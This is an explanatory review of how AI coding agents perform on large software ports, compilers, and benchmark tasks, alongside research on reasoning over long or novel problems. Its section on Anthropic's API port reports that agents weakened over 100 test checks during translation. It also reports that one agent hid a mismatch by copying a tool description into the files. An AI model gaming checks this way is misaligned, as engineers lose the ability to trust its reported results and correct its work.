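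GitHub's port of the software that runs its Copilot agent was larger. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, puts the cost at roughly $120,000. GitHub claimed that "just one engineer" did the work with a team of agents, but Jovanović notes that while Stephen Toub led the port, teammates reviewed code and built the parts that connect the runtime to other software. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team replaced the old code in 128 separate changes while still releasing new versions. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's estimate that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

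Two other ports relied even more directly on comparison with the original. Willison (2026) quotes the developer who translated the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, a web browser, and required identical output from the old and new versions. @IT's *「100万行コード移行は4年がかり」はもう昔話 Claude Codeで「2週間」に縮める6ステップ／ベストプラクティス* (2026) describes a port by Mike Krieger of Anthropic. Krieger had no reusable tests, so he built seven realistic scenarios and treated every change in behaviour as a bug.

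| Project | Translation | Size | Time | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Zig to Rust | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days | Existing tests that work on both versions |
| GitHub Copilot's agent runtime | TypeScript to Rust | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks | Automated tests and human review |
| Ladybird's JavaScript engine | C++ to Rust | About 25,000 lines of Rust | 2 weeks | Identical output from both versions |
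| Krieger's internal tool | Python to TypeScript | 165,000 lines of TypeScript | A weekend | Output of every command compared with the original |

Each row is a single case, and the times are not comparable because the Copilot team kept adding features during the port and Krieger's tool had far fewer users to disrupt.

### When the tests are too weak

In another port, the tests were a poor substitute for the original program. Anthropic used Claude agents to translate its main API, through which other programs send requests to Claude, from Python to Rust. The agents wrote a first version of the core in about a week. menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API* reports that in April 2026 the new version passed about 98% of its tests but matched the old one on only about a quarter of the real inputs that engineers compared. The engineers also found more than 100 checks that the agents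 had weakened when translating the tests.

Even if the tests are sound, a port can have a high pass rate and a low match rate, because one request depends on many behaviours. If a request depends on 69 behaviours and the port gets each one right 98% of the time, independently, the chance that it gets all 69 right is 0.98^69, or about 25%.

The engineers therefore sent real requests through both versions and compared the results at each stage. Claude can answer the same request differently each time, so they ran the model once and replayed its output through the new code. *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026) describes one agent that made a mismatch disappear by copying a missing tool description into the files. An engineer rejected the change. The first version of the port took a week to write, but checking and repairing it took months, and Anthropic moved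 public traffic to the new version in September.

According to @IT, Anthropic's guide to such projects recommends checking the tests themselves. Engineers should first confirm that the original program passes, then break it on purpose and confirm that the broken version fails. A second agent should also look for checks that became weaker in translation.

### Writing a familiar kind of program

A compiler turns code written by people into instructions for a machine. Compilers for C, a language from the 1970s, are among the best-documented programs in computing. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, asked 16 agents to write one from scratch in Rust. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. Their compiler can build version 6.9 of Linux, a widely used operating system, for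 three families of processor. It can also compile the databases Carlini used as further tests, but it lacks a component that Linux needs to start up on an ordinary PC.

The agents had no original to translate, and without internet access they could not look up another compiler's code as they worked. But their model, Claude Opus 4.6, had very probably trained on compiler textbooks and the code of public compilers. Carlini stresses that the project also needed an almost perfect automatic checker, because nobody was supervising the agents' individual decisions. For Linux, the checker compiled most of the files with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. This helped to locate the files that caused a failure.

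Carlini found that the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but still could not compile large real projects. C compilers were just as well documented when those models came out, so the later success must be partly due to better models or better use of feedback. One project per model is too little evidence to tell how much.

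Willison (2026) summarises a review of the compiler by Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, a set of tools that many modern compilers depend on. Lattner was generally impressed and compared the result to a competent textbook implementation. The compiler used known techniques, and some design choices seemed to be made more for passing the tests than for general use. Lattner concluded that AI is automating implementation, which makes design more important. Compiler engineers had not previously seen agents assemble so many known techniques into one working program with so little supervision.

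A second case, vinext, also had a well-documented target. It reimplements the programming interface of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. According to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, one engineer and an AI agent covered 94% of that interface in about a week, for roughly $1,100. According to the project's own account, its success depended on four conditions, the first being a well-specified target, and the method would work much less well if any one were missing.

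### Private code and changed libraries

A company's private code can contain functions, file layouts and coding habits that are absent from a model's training data, even when the programming language is common. SWE-bench Pro, the successor to SWE-bench Verified, can be used to compare how models perform on public and private code. Scale AI, which created it, took 731 tasks from 11 public projects and 276 from the private code of 18 start-ups. The company chose public projects whose licences discourage commercial developers from training on them, although a licence cannot guarantee that nobody did.

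In Scale AI's 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones, while GPT-5 solved about 23% and roughly 15%. Each difference has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so GPT-5's gap of about 8 points is unlikely to be chance, but Opus's gap of 5 could be. The uncertainty is larger than this because tasks from the same project tend to be alike. The private tasks, which come from start-ups' code, may also be harder because the code is less well documented or the tasks need larger changes.

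These scores are well out of date, since leading models now solve most of the public tasks. The benchmark also contains many broken tasks, and if the private set has a different share of them, some of the gap in scores comes from that difference rather than from novelty.

More recent evidence from private code comes from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that by the second quarter of 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that entered the company's products. Anthropic judged that Claude's code had been somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 and was now about equal. Unfamiliar conventions evidently do not prevent models from writing most of the code. But this share does not measure how often Claude succeeds, because engineers choose the tasks, correct the agents and discard what fails. Anthropic's engineers also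 know the model unusually well.

A narrower test is whether a model can write code for a particular version of a software library, a package of ready-made functions that programmers share. A new version may rename a function or change what it returns, so code that was correct in the training data can be wrong for that version. GitChameleon 2.0, a 2025 benchmark, has 328 Python problems that each require a specific library version. The leading commercial models of the time solved about half of them in a single attempt. Most of the required versions were older than the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably trained on code for the right version along with code for several others.

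A library version released after the training cutoff is a stricter test, but the result depends heavily on whether the model can use tools. A model answering from memory can only guess at what changed, while an agent can read the installed library, run its program and see the error message. A low score without tools would therefore be weak evidence of how an agent would do in practice.

### Designs with few close examples

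In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for training a small chatbot from scratch. He wrote nearly all of it by hand and said that coding agents had been of little help, possibly because the code was too far from their training data. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that month, he gave the example of nanochat's own short routine for keeping several processors in step during training. The models kept trying to replace it with the component that most projects use, which he did not want.

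GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it decoded rare ciphers into common English sentences. In both cases the model replaced something unusual with something more probable. But Karpathy's account describes one expert's experience with 2025 models. He did not count successes and failures, or give the models the same tasks in a more conventional program. The standard component may also have been a reasonable suggestion from the perspective of someone who did not know Karpathy's goal.

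By March 2026 Karpathy was getting useful work from an agent on the same code. He let it adjust nanochat's training program for about two days, and it kept any change that made the trained model's predictions more accurate. It found about 20 improvements, which together cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Unusual code therefore does not by itself prevent newer agents from doing useful work. But this task was much easier to check than the earlier ones because every experiment produced a numerical score. It did not test whether the agent would follow an unusual design when doing so did not improve the score.

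Anthropic's internal tests show the same improvement on a similar task, making training code run faster. The Decoder reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview a year later. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. In the same data, Claude's success rate on open-ended problems has risen sharply since early 2026. These problems are closer to the question of design, but they can still have many precedents, so the success rate doesn't separate novel problems from familiar ones.

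Scion, a system that Anthropic built to store and track its own code, is a larger example of design work. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* reports that seven people using coding agents took five months to design and build it, along with a code-review tool and several related systems, and to move the company over. Scion replaced Git, the industry standard, and has a completely different architecture. A comparable project at Google took more than four years and a larger team, although it faced greater challenges.

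Scion had some precedent in Google's system. People also led the project, so its speed is evidence about what engineers and agents can do together. Judging how well the agents handled the parts with no existing solution to copy would require a record of who made the main design decisions and how many of the agents' proposals the engineers rejected.

### Separating novelty from size, requirements and tests

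Projects with less precedent than ports also tend to have vaguer requirements and fewer ready-made tests, and they may involve more complicated code. Any of these differences could lower a model's success rate.

In *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) tested how added complexity affects model performance. Their tool, GeneBench, rewrites short benchmark programs to resemble real software without changing what they do, for example by moving a calculation into another file or adding calls to outside libraries. Across 13 models and four kinds of task, including bug repair and predicting a program's output, performance fell by 35.2% on average. Complexity can therefore lower scores even when the underlying problem is familiar.

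But the rewritten programs were also less familiar than the originals, which many models had probably trained on. Some of the added code doesn't affect the output, such as a statistical test whose result the program never uses. GeneBench may therefore combine the effects of greater complexity, less overlap with training data, and irrelevant code, which is similar to the remarks about small kiwis in the school mathematics problems.

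The number of lines alone is a poor guide to a project's difficulty. Bun was many times larger than nanochat, but the agents translating it could work on one file at a time and find most of their mistakes by running tests. In a new design, a choice in one file may restrict what is possible in the others, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

A failure caused by unclear requirements can also look like an inability to deal with novelty. An agent that uses a standard component in nanochat may not understand the code, or may not know that the programmer wants to avoid that component. If clear written instructions fix the problem, the missing information contributed more to the failure than the unusual design did.

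A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could write two versions of a program, one conventional and one unusual, with the same functions and about the same length. They would then ask agents to add the same features to both, varying whether the agents had written design rules and whether they had access to the tests. If agents did worse on the unusual version even with clear rules and good tests, that would be strong evidence that novelty itself was the cause. If the gap appeared only without the rules, the agents would mainly have lacked information about what the programmer wanted.

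## Known steps in new combinations and at greater length

Large software projects combine many familiar steps, so when an agent fails, it is hard to tell whether one step was too difficult, there were too many steps, or the combination was new. Puzzles and artificial tasks make these explanations easier to separate, because researchers can keep every step familiar and change only the number of steps or their arrangement. If they also train the model from scratch, they know exactly which arrangements it was trained on.

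### How errors accumulate

If a model gets each step right independently with probability p, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, it solves an n-step problem with probability p^n.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A fall in success with length is not evidence of memorisation. Someone who understands addition may still make more mistakes on a long column of figures than on a short one. There is evidence of another problem only if success on long problems is lower than success on short ones predicts. If a model solves 90% of 10-step problems, accumulated errors alone would leave it solving about 35% of 100-step problems. A score of 5% would mean that the steps had become less reliable as the problem grew.

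Self-correction changes these figures a great deal. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But if it also changes 0.5% of its correct steps into wrong ones, the success rate falls to 55%. A check from outside the model, such as a compiler or a set of tests, can catch mistakes that the model would miss.

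*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) used multi-digit multiplication to study the limits of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Multiplication suits this purpose because its basic steps are familiar and their number grows quickly. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes 9 single-digit products, and two ten-digit numbers take 100, before any carrying or adding. If a model got each product right 98% of the time, its chance of getting them all right would fall from 83% to 13%.

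Agents can now avoid the problem by running a line of code that multiplies the numbers exactly. For models working without code, *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeats another task from *Faith and Fate*, in which the model has to pick numbers from a list to get the largest total without picking two neighbours. From 4, 9, 6, 1, 7, the best choice is 4, 6 and 7, which add up to 17. Although the prompt included the full method, accuracy fell as the list grew, and for every model tested it followed the curve that the paper's theory of errors predicts. This suggests that the models were using a procedure imperfectly rather than having no procedure.

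### Longer routes on familiar and unfamiliar maps

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested new arrangements and greater length separately. They trained a small model from scratch to find shortest routes on grid maps with some connections blocked. First they trained it on random walks across all the maps, including the test maps, so that it could learn which points were connected. Then they trained it on shortest routes from a single map with 2,000 points. Given a start and an end, the model had to write the whole route as a list of compass directions, without writing any working first.

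The model found the shortest route more than 90% of the time on maps where it had never practised doing so, provided the routes were no longer than those in its training. It can't have been looking up stored routes, because the new maps shared no points with the map it had practised on. Its success rate fell sharply, even on that map, for routes of more than 20 moves, which were longer than any in its training.

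To find out why, the researchers split each long route into two halves, both within the range of lengths used in training, and gave the model each half as a separate problem.

| | Routes of 21–30 moves | Routes of 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| One half solved | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both halves solved separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route solved | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole route solved, if both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

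The model could solve both halves of about 80% of the longer routes, so it should have solved about 80% of the full routes if errors had only accumulated. It solved 53%, so most of the drop came from having to produce both halves in one go. Letting the model try ten times and keeping the shortest route raised the scores but did not stop the decline.

A small change to the training data fixed much of the problem. Success on routes of 30 moves rose to nearly 90% when routes of 32 and 34 moves made up about 1% of the training data. Adding routes of 22 and 24 moves did little, even at 12% of the data, and adding routes of 80 moves made the results worse. The result shows that the model needed very little training at the new length. It does not show that the model can extend its method to any length, because a 30-move route falls within the training range once the data includes longer ones.

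The variety of the training problems also mattered. With a small training set, the model solved 94% of routes on new maps if every example had a different start or end. It solved only 82% if the same number of examples covered fewer pairs of points, with up to 32 different shortest routes for each pair.

### Two operations in a new combination

A much narrower training set led to a very different result. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained tiny models to apply two operations to four-letter strings. One moves each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, wrapping from Z back to A, which would turn APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the last letter to the front, which would give EAPPL. Each problem used two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate result before the answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought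 reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model on three of the four ordered pairs that two operations can form, then tested it on the fourth, which applied one operation twice. The model had practised both operations, but it got only 0.01% of the answers right, compared with 100% on familiar pairs. It wrote the correct intermediate result every time and then went wrong on the second step. The researchers explain that it was following the most similar pair from its training.

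However, little in the training data would have taught the model to do anything else. If the missing pair is "move the last letter, then move the last letter again", every training problem that starts by moving the last letter continues with the alphabet shift. The model could learn the shortcut "after moving the last letter, shift the alphabet", which fits the training data as well as the intended rule does. With hundreds of operations in many different orders, a shortcut like this would soon fail.

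The models also failed at new lengths. After training on strings of four letters, they got no strings of three or five letters right, and they tended to add or drop letters to return to four. Models trained on two-step problems could not solve one-step or three-step problems. Changes to the format of the question also caused errors, especially meaningless tokens inserted among the letters or operations.

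Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is pattern matching that breaks down outside the training distribution, and they expect the same of large models. Their results were similar across the model sizes they tested, but a larger model trained on the same two operations still has very few examples from which to learn a general rule. A tiny amount of training on a new combination, about 0.015% in one experiment, was enough for the models to start getting it right. The researchers see this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. It could equally mean that the models already had most of the skill they needed, as GPT-4 seemed to when a few worked examples greatly improved its addition in base 9.

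### New behaviour and new structure

A program can be new in what it does or in how it is put together. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) measured these two kinds of novelty separately. They listed about 7 million short arithmetic programs, such as sin(x) + x, with at most six operations. A model received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a program that produced the outputs from the inputs. For sin(x) + x, one pair would be an input of 1 and an output of about 1.84.

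The researchers placed every program on two maps. Programs were close together on the first map if their graphs had similar shapes, and on the second if their formulas had similar structures. The researchers trained models on programs from the central 80% of a map and tested them on unseen programs from either the centre or the outer 20%.

| Kind of novelty | pass@1, centre | pass@1, outer region | pass@10, centre | pass@10, outer region |
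|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% | 41.6% | 30.5% |

New behaviour made no difference to pass@1, but new structure lowered it by almost a third. The models evidently had more trouble writing formulas with an unfamiliar form than using familiar formulas to produce unfamiliar curves. Larger models did better on both, but the gap for new structures remained.

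The experiment does not fully separate structure from difficulty, because formulas at the edge of the map may also be longer or more complicated. The models were also small and had to write the program without any intermediate reasoning. Even on central programs, they failed more than 80% of the time on the first attempt. Still, this is one of the few studies in which researchers measured the distance between a test program and the training data, and the result depends heavily on which distance they measured.

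### Harder instances, joined skills and new strategies

Researchers seldom know what a larger model was first trained on, but they can control its later training. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *OMEGA*, using 40 kinds of computer-generated mathematics problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time. They then tested it on problems that differed from those in one of three ways, based on the philosopher Margaret Boden's kinds of creativity.

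| Test | Practice problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harder instances | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
| Joined skills | Find the highest common factor of 21,385 and 2,961, and separately find the roots of a polynomial | Find the highest common factor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| A change of strategy | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies each of c, a and b |

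You join the skills in the second example by factorising the polynomials into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), then taking the factor they share, x² + 1. The usual method in the third example is to count the words for each possible number of c's, which gets very long as n grows. It is much quicker to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter, because only those need more copies than are available. For five-letter words, that gives 243 − 3 = 240.

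Reinforcement learning helped most with the practised skills and with slightly harder versions of them. On one family of logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the practised difficulty levels and 53 points at the next level up. Gains elsewhere were often much smaller.

| Problem | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Highest common factor, level 3, after practice on levels 1–2 | 6% | 10% |
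| Highest common factor, level 5, after practice on levels 1–4 | 3% | 3% |
| Rotating polygons, a practised skill | 13% | About 83% |
| Matching patterns, a practised skill | 6% | 22% |
| Highest common factor joined with polynomial roots | No improvement | |
| Matrix rank, where the practised method no longer works well | 70% | 40% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that models can master two skills and still fail to join them, but a score of 22% on pattern matching is not mastery. With that score, even a model that joined pattern matching and polygon rotation perfectly would solve only about 18% of problems that needed both. For some pairs of skills, a low combined score may therefore reflect weakness in the separate skills more than failure to join them. Scores on two pairs did improve, by 7.5 and 15 points, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers replaced the practised skills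 with similar ones.

The matrix-rank result is better evidence that practice can entrench a method. After training, the model scored 56 points higher on the practised kind of problem but 30 points lower on the kind that needed a different approach. On most of the other problems that needed a new strategy, it scored close to zero before and after training. Its score rose by 10 points in one setting, but only because the old method still worked on some of the easier problems.

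Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, without further training. Accuracy started near 100% on the easiest levels and fell towards zero on the hardest. Accumulated calculation errors do not seem to fully explain the decline. When DeepSeek-R1 answered a matrix-rank problem incorrectly, calculations made up about 65% of its reasoning at the lowest level but less than 40% at the highest, where it guessed the answer more often. Its calculations were also more accurate at the higher levels.

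In about 38% of wrong responses at the lowest level, the model found the right answer and then changed it while trying to correct itself. In other cases, it moved from one wrong answer to another without ever reaching the right one.

These models are out of date, and the training experiment used a small one. Newer systems earned full marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, where problems often require several methods together, which rules out a general inability to combine mathematical skills. But the olympiad does not repeat the experiment in *OMEGA*, because its archives contain many solutions that combine the same skills, so a model may have practised the combination and not only the separate skills.

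### The dispute over puzzles

In the best-known experiment on length, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing their rules (*The Illusion of Thinking*, June 2025). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

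The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all of which could reason at length before answering but couldn't run code. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, but by eight disks the models were beginning to fail, and with more disks their success rates fell to zero. As the puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but they wrote less as their success rates neared zero, though they could have written much more. Giving them the full method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

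Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning. However, accumulated errors would produce much of the Hanoi result. *The Illusion of Thinking* gives DeepSeek-R1's success rate with eight disks as 18.2%, which implies that 99.3% of its moves were correct if they were independent. The same accuracy per move would give a success rate of only about 3% with nine disks and 0.1% with ten. With 25 attempts at each size, a sudden drop to zero at nine disks is not surprising.

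A constant error rate does not explain all of these results. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, although it made more than 100 correct moves with 10. In another puzzle, River Crossing, it usually made a mistake by the fourth move of an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing may be rare on the web, so the models may have seen fewer examples of them in training. They did not measure how common either puzzle was in the training data.

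#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the results reflected the experiment's design. One objection was that long solutions might exceed the models' output limits. At Lawsen's estimate of about 10 tokens per move, however, an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the 64,000-token limit would not matter until 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen therefore suggested that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that said it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

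Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer was not the main cause. Every move still had to be right, however, so errors could accumulate as before. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to have trouble at four disks. They often kept making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

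Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was much stronger. In this puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The Apple researchers used versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution, and counted every attempt at them as a failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

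That version takes nearly 200 crossings but is simple, because one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when comparing different puzzles. The impossible versions do not account for all the failures in the Apple study, because Claude also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved.

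#### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models almost always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one is little evidence of whether a model can reason through the steps. They compare letting a model write a program to letting students use software in an exam on integration.

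The reply is partly convincing, because the Hanoi program is a standard exercise in programming courses. But the experiment in which models were given the method has a similar weakness as evidence about reasoning. If a model still fails when given the method, its difficulty is in carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake, which people also find hard without a pencil or a physical puzzle.

Later work has focused on this execution problem. *A model of errors in transformers* describes a Hanoi test that shuffled the disk labels, so that models could not recite a memorised solution, and gave them a simple rule for choosing each disk. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences. *LEAD* (2026) also gives models the best strategy, and it separates mistakes in choosing a move from mistakes in keeping track of the disks. It identifies failure to recover from an error as the main obstacle in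 long runs.

### Do the results hold for leading models?

The small models' failure to combine two operations is a poor predictor of how leading models perform. Claude Opus 4.6 reused and combined its own code to solve a new problem in Brainfuck. Leading models have trained on an enormous variety of combinations, while the models in the study by Zhao and colleagues trained on three at most.

There is some evidence that variety also helps a larger model. Tong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 mathematics problems of one type. Accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the problems covered as many different sets of operations as possible, but only to 72% when the researchers used fewer problems with ten solutions each. A 7-billion-parameter model is still far smaller than the leading ones, so this is only limited evidence about them.

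The decline with length carries over, at least when models work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus on circuit problems of adjustable depth. Each model solved 3 problems out of 100 at a depth of 127, and at a depth of 255 Sol solved 1 and Opus none. If each level of depth is one step, 3% accuracy at depth 127 is equivalent to 97.3% reliability per step, so the models may have been using the correct method. With a tool for running code, accuracy on deep problems was 88%.

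The tiny route-finding models had to answer without written reasoning, and leading models are also much weaker under that condition. *Think Fast* (2026) measures tasks by how long they take people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time without writing out its reasoning. The estimate rose from about 0.9 minutes for GPT-4 to about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, though the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 is very wide, from 0.8 to 62 minutes. Results from models that have to answer directly should therefore not be used to predict what the same models can do when they reason at length.

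Agents can write notes, run code and check their work, but they still succeed less often on long tasks. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests agents on chains of small scientific investigations, such as finding counterfeit coins in batches from several mints. A strong model solved most of the short chains but only 8 of 14 chains with eight stages, while a reference solver solved 13. On three sets of longer chains, with 12 to 20 stages, GPT-6.1 Sol solved at most 2 out of 8 chains per set.

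Accumulated errors would also produce roughly these figures. An agent that got each stage right 93% of the time, independently, would complete 56% of eight-stage chains and 23% of twenty-stage ones. There were too few attempts to tell whether the agents also became less reliable at each stage as the chains grew.

The harness affects how quickly success falls as sequences get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) requires models to write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, but it fell much less when the model worked through OpenAI's Codex agent. Claude Fable 5.1's score also declined more gradually with Anthropic's coding agent than without it.

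*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) contains 77 long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 41.6% of the tasks and the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed 22.1%. Early in long runs, half of Sol's commands repeated an earlier command, compared with 28% of GPT-6 Astra's. An agent that keeps repeating itself uses up its budget without making progress, which is a different problem from making occasional mistakes.

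Long tasks can still succeed when something outside the model catches the errors. The translation of Bun took far more steps than any of these puzzles, but a compiler and tests were there to catch most of the mistakes. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, the model got no feedback when a move was illegal, and one wrong move out of 255 counted as a complete failure.

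## Working out unstated rules in new environments

In most of the puzzles and long tasks described so far, the model knew the rules and the goal. A player in an unfamiliar game may know neither and have to learn both by acting, like someone sorting invented symbols without being told their order.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, created the best-known series of tests for this ability. In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined a system's intelligence by how little experience it needs to become good at new tasks, given what it already knows. By this definition, a chess program that needed millions of practice games can be extremely skilled without being very intelligent. Chollet published the first test, ARC-AGI-1, alongside the paper, and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series.

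### Puzzles with a few examples

In ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies that rule to a new grid. For example, if a red block moves from the top of the grid to the bottom row in one pair, and a blue block does the same in another, the rule is probably that objects fall. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a puzzle typically comes with two to six example pairs, and the rule changes from one puzzle to the next.

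People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. In 2020, the winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Leading models now solve almost all the puzzles in both tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026.

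Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of this rise. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had evidently trained on a lot of ARC material. Keeping the test puzzles private prevents a model from memorising their answers, but a developer can still generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize could not tell whether any developer had done this on purpose, or how much it had raised scores.

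Cognizant's researchers trained a tiny model, with 75 million parameters, on ARC data alone. This practice on the format let the model, with two attempts per puzzle, solve about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2's.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 handmade games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and explains how to reply, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

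ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* describes a game called ls20, in which the player moves around a map and must put a symbol through several transformations before bringing it to a matching object. A new player has to discover how to move, what changes the symbol and that the symbol must match the object. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the designers tried to make the games unfamiliar. They avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures, conventions such as green for "go", and similarities to existing video games. They also compared the games with one another by writing programs to solve them. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, two games with 300-line solutions would fail this check if a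 single 300-line program solved both. The check doesn't measure how far the games are from any model's training data.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and another 55 for its competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would help less.

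### Scoring by the number of actions

If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model scores (h / a)² on that level. With a baseline of 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A model that beats the baseline can score up to 115%, which can make up for a slower level in the same game. Reasoning between actions does not count toward the number of actions.

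Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on every level, and a model completes the first three levels in 20, 25 and 40 actions but fails the fourth. Its level scores are 100%, 64%, 25%, 0% and 0%, so its score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 64% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 20.2%

The model completed 60% of the levels but scored only about 20%, so these scores are not the share of games or levels solved.

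Accounts of the human baseline differ because it changed in April 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rule, under which the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and each level's score was capped at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player on each level and a cap of 115%, partly because an unlucky early choice in one of the games could ruin a player's score under the stricter baseline. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, and results from September onwards use the median.

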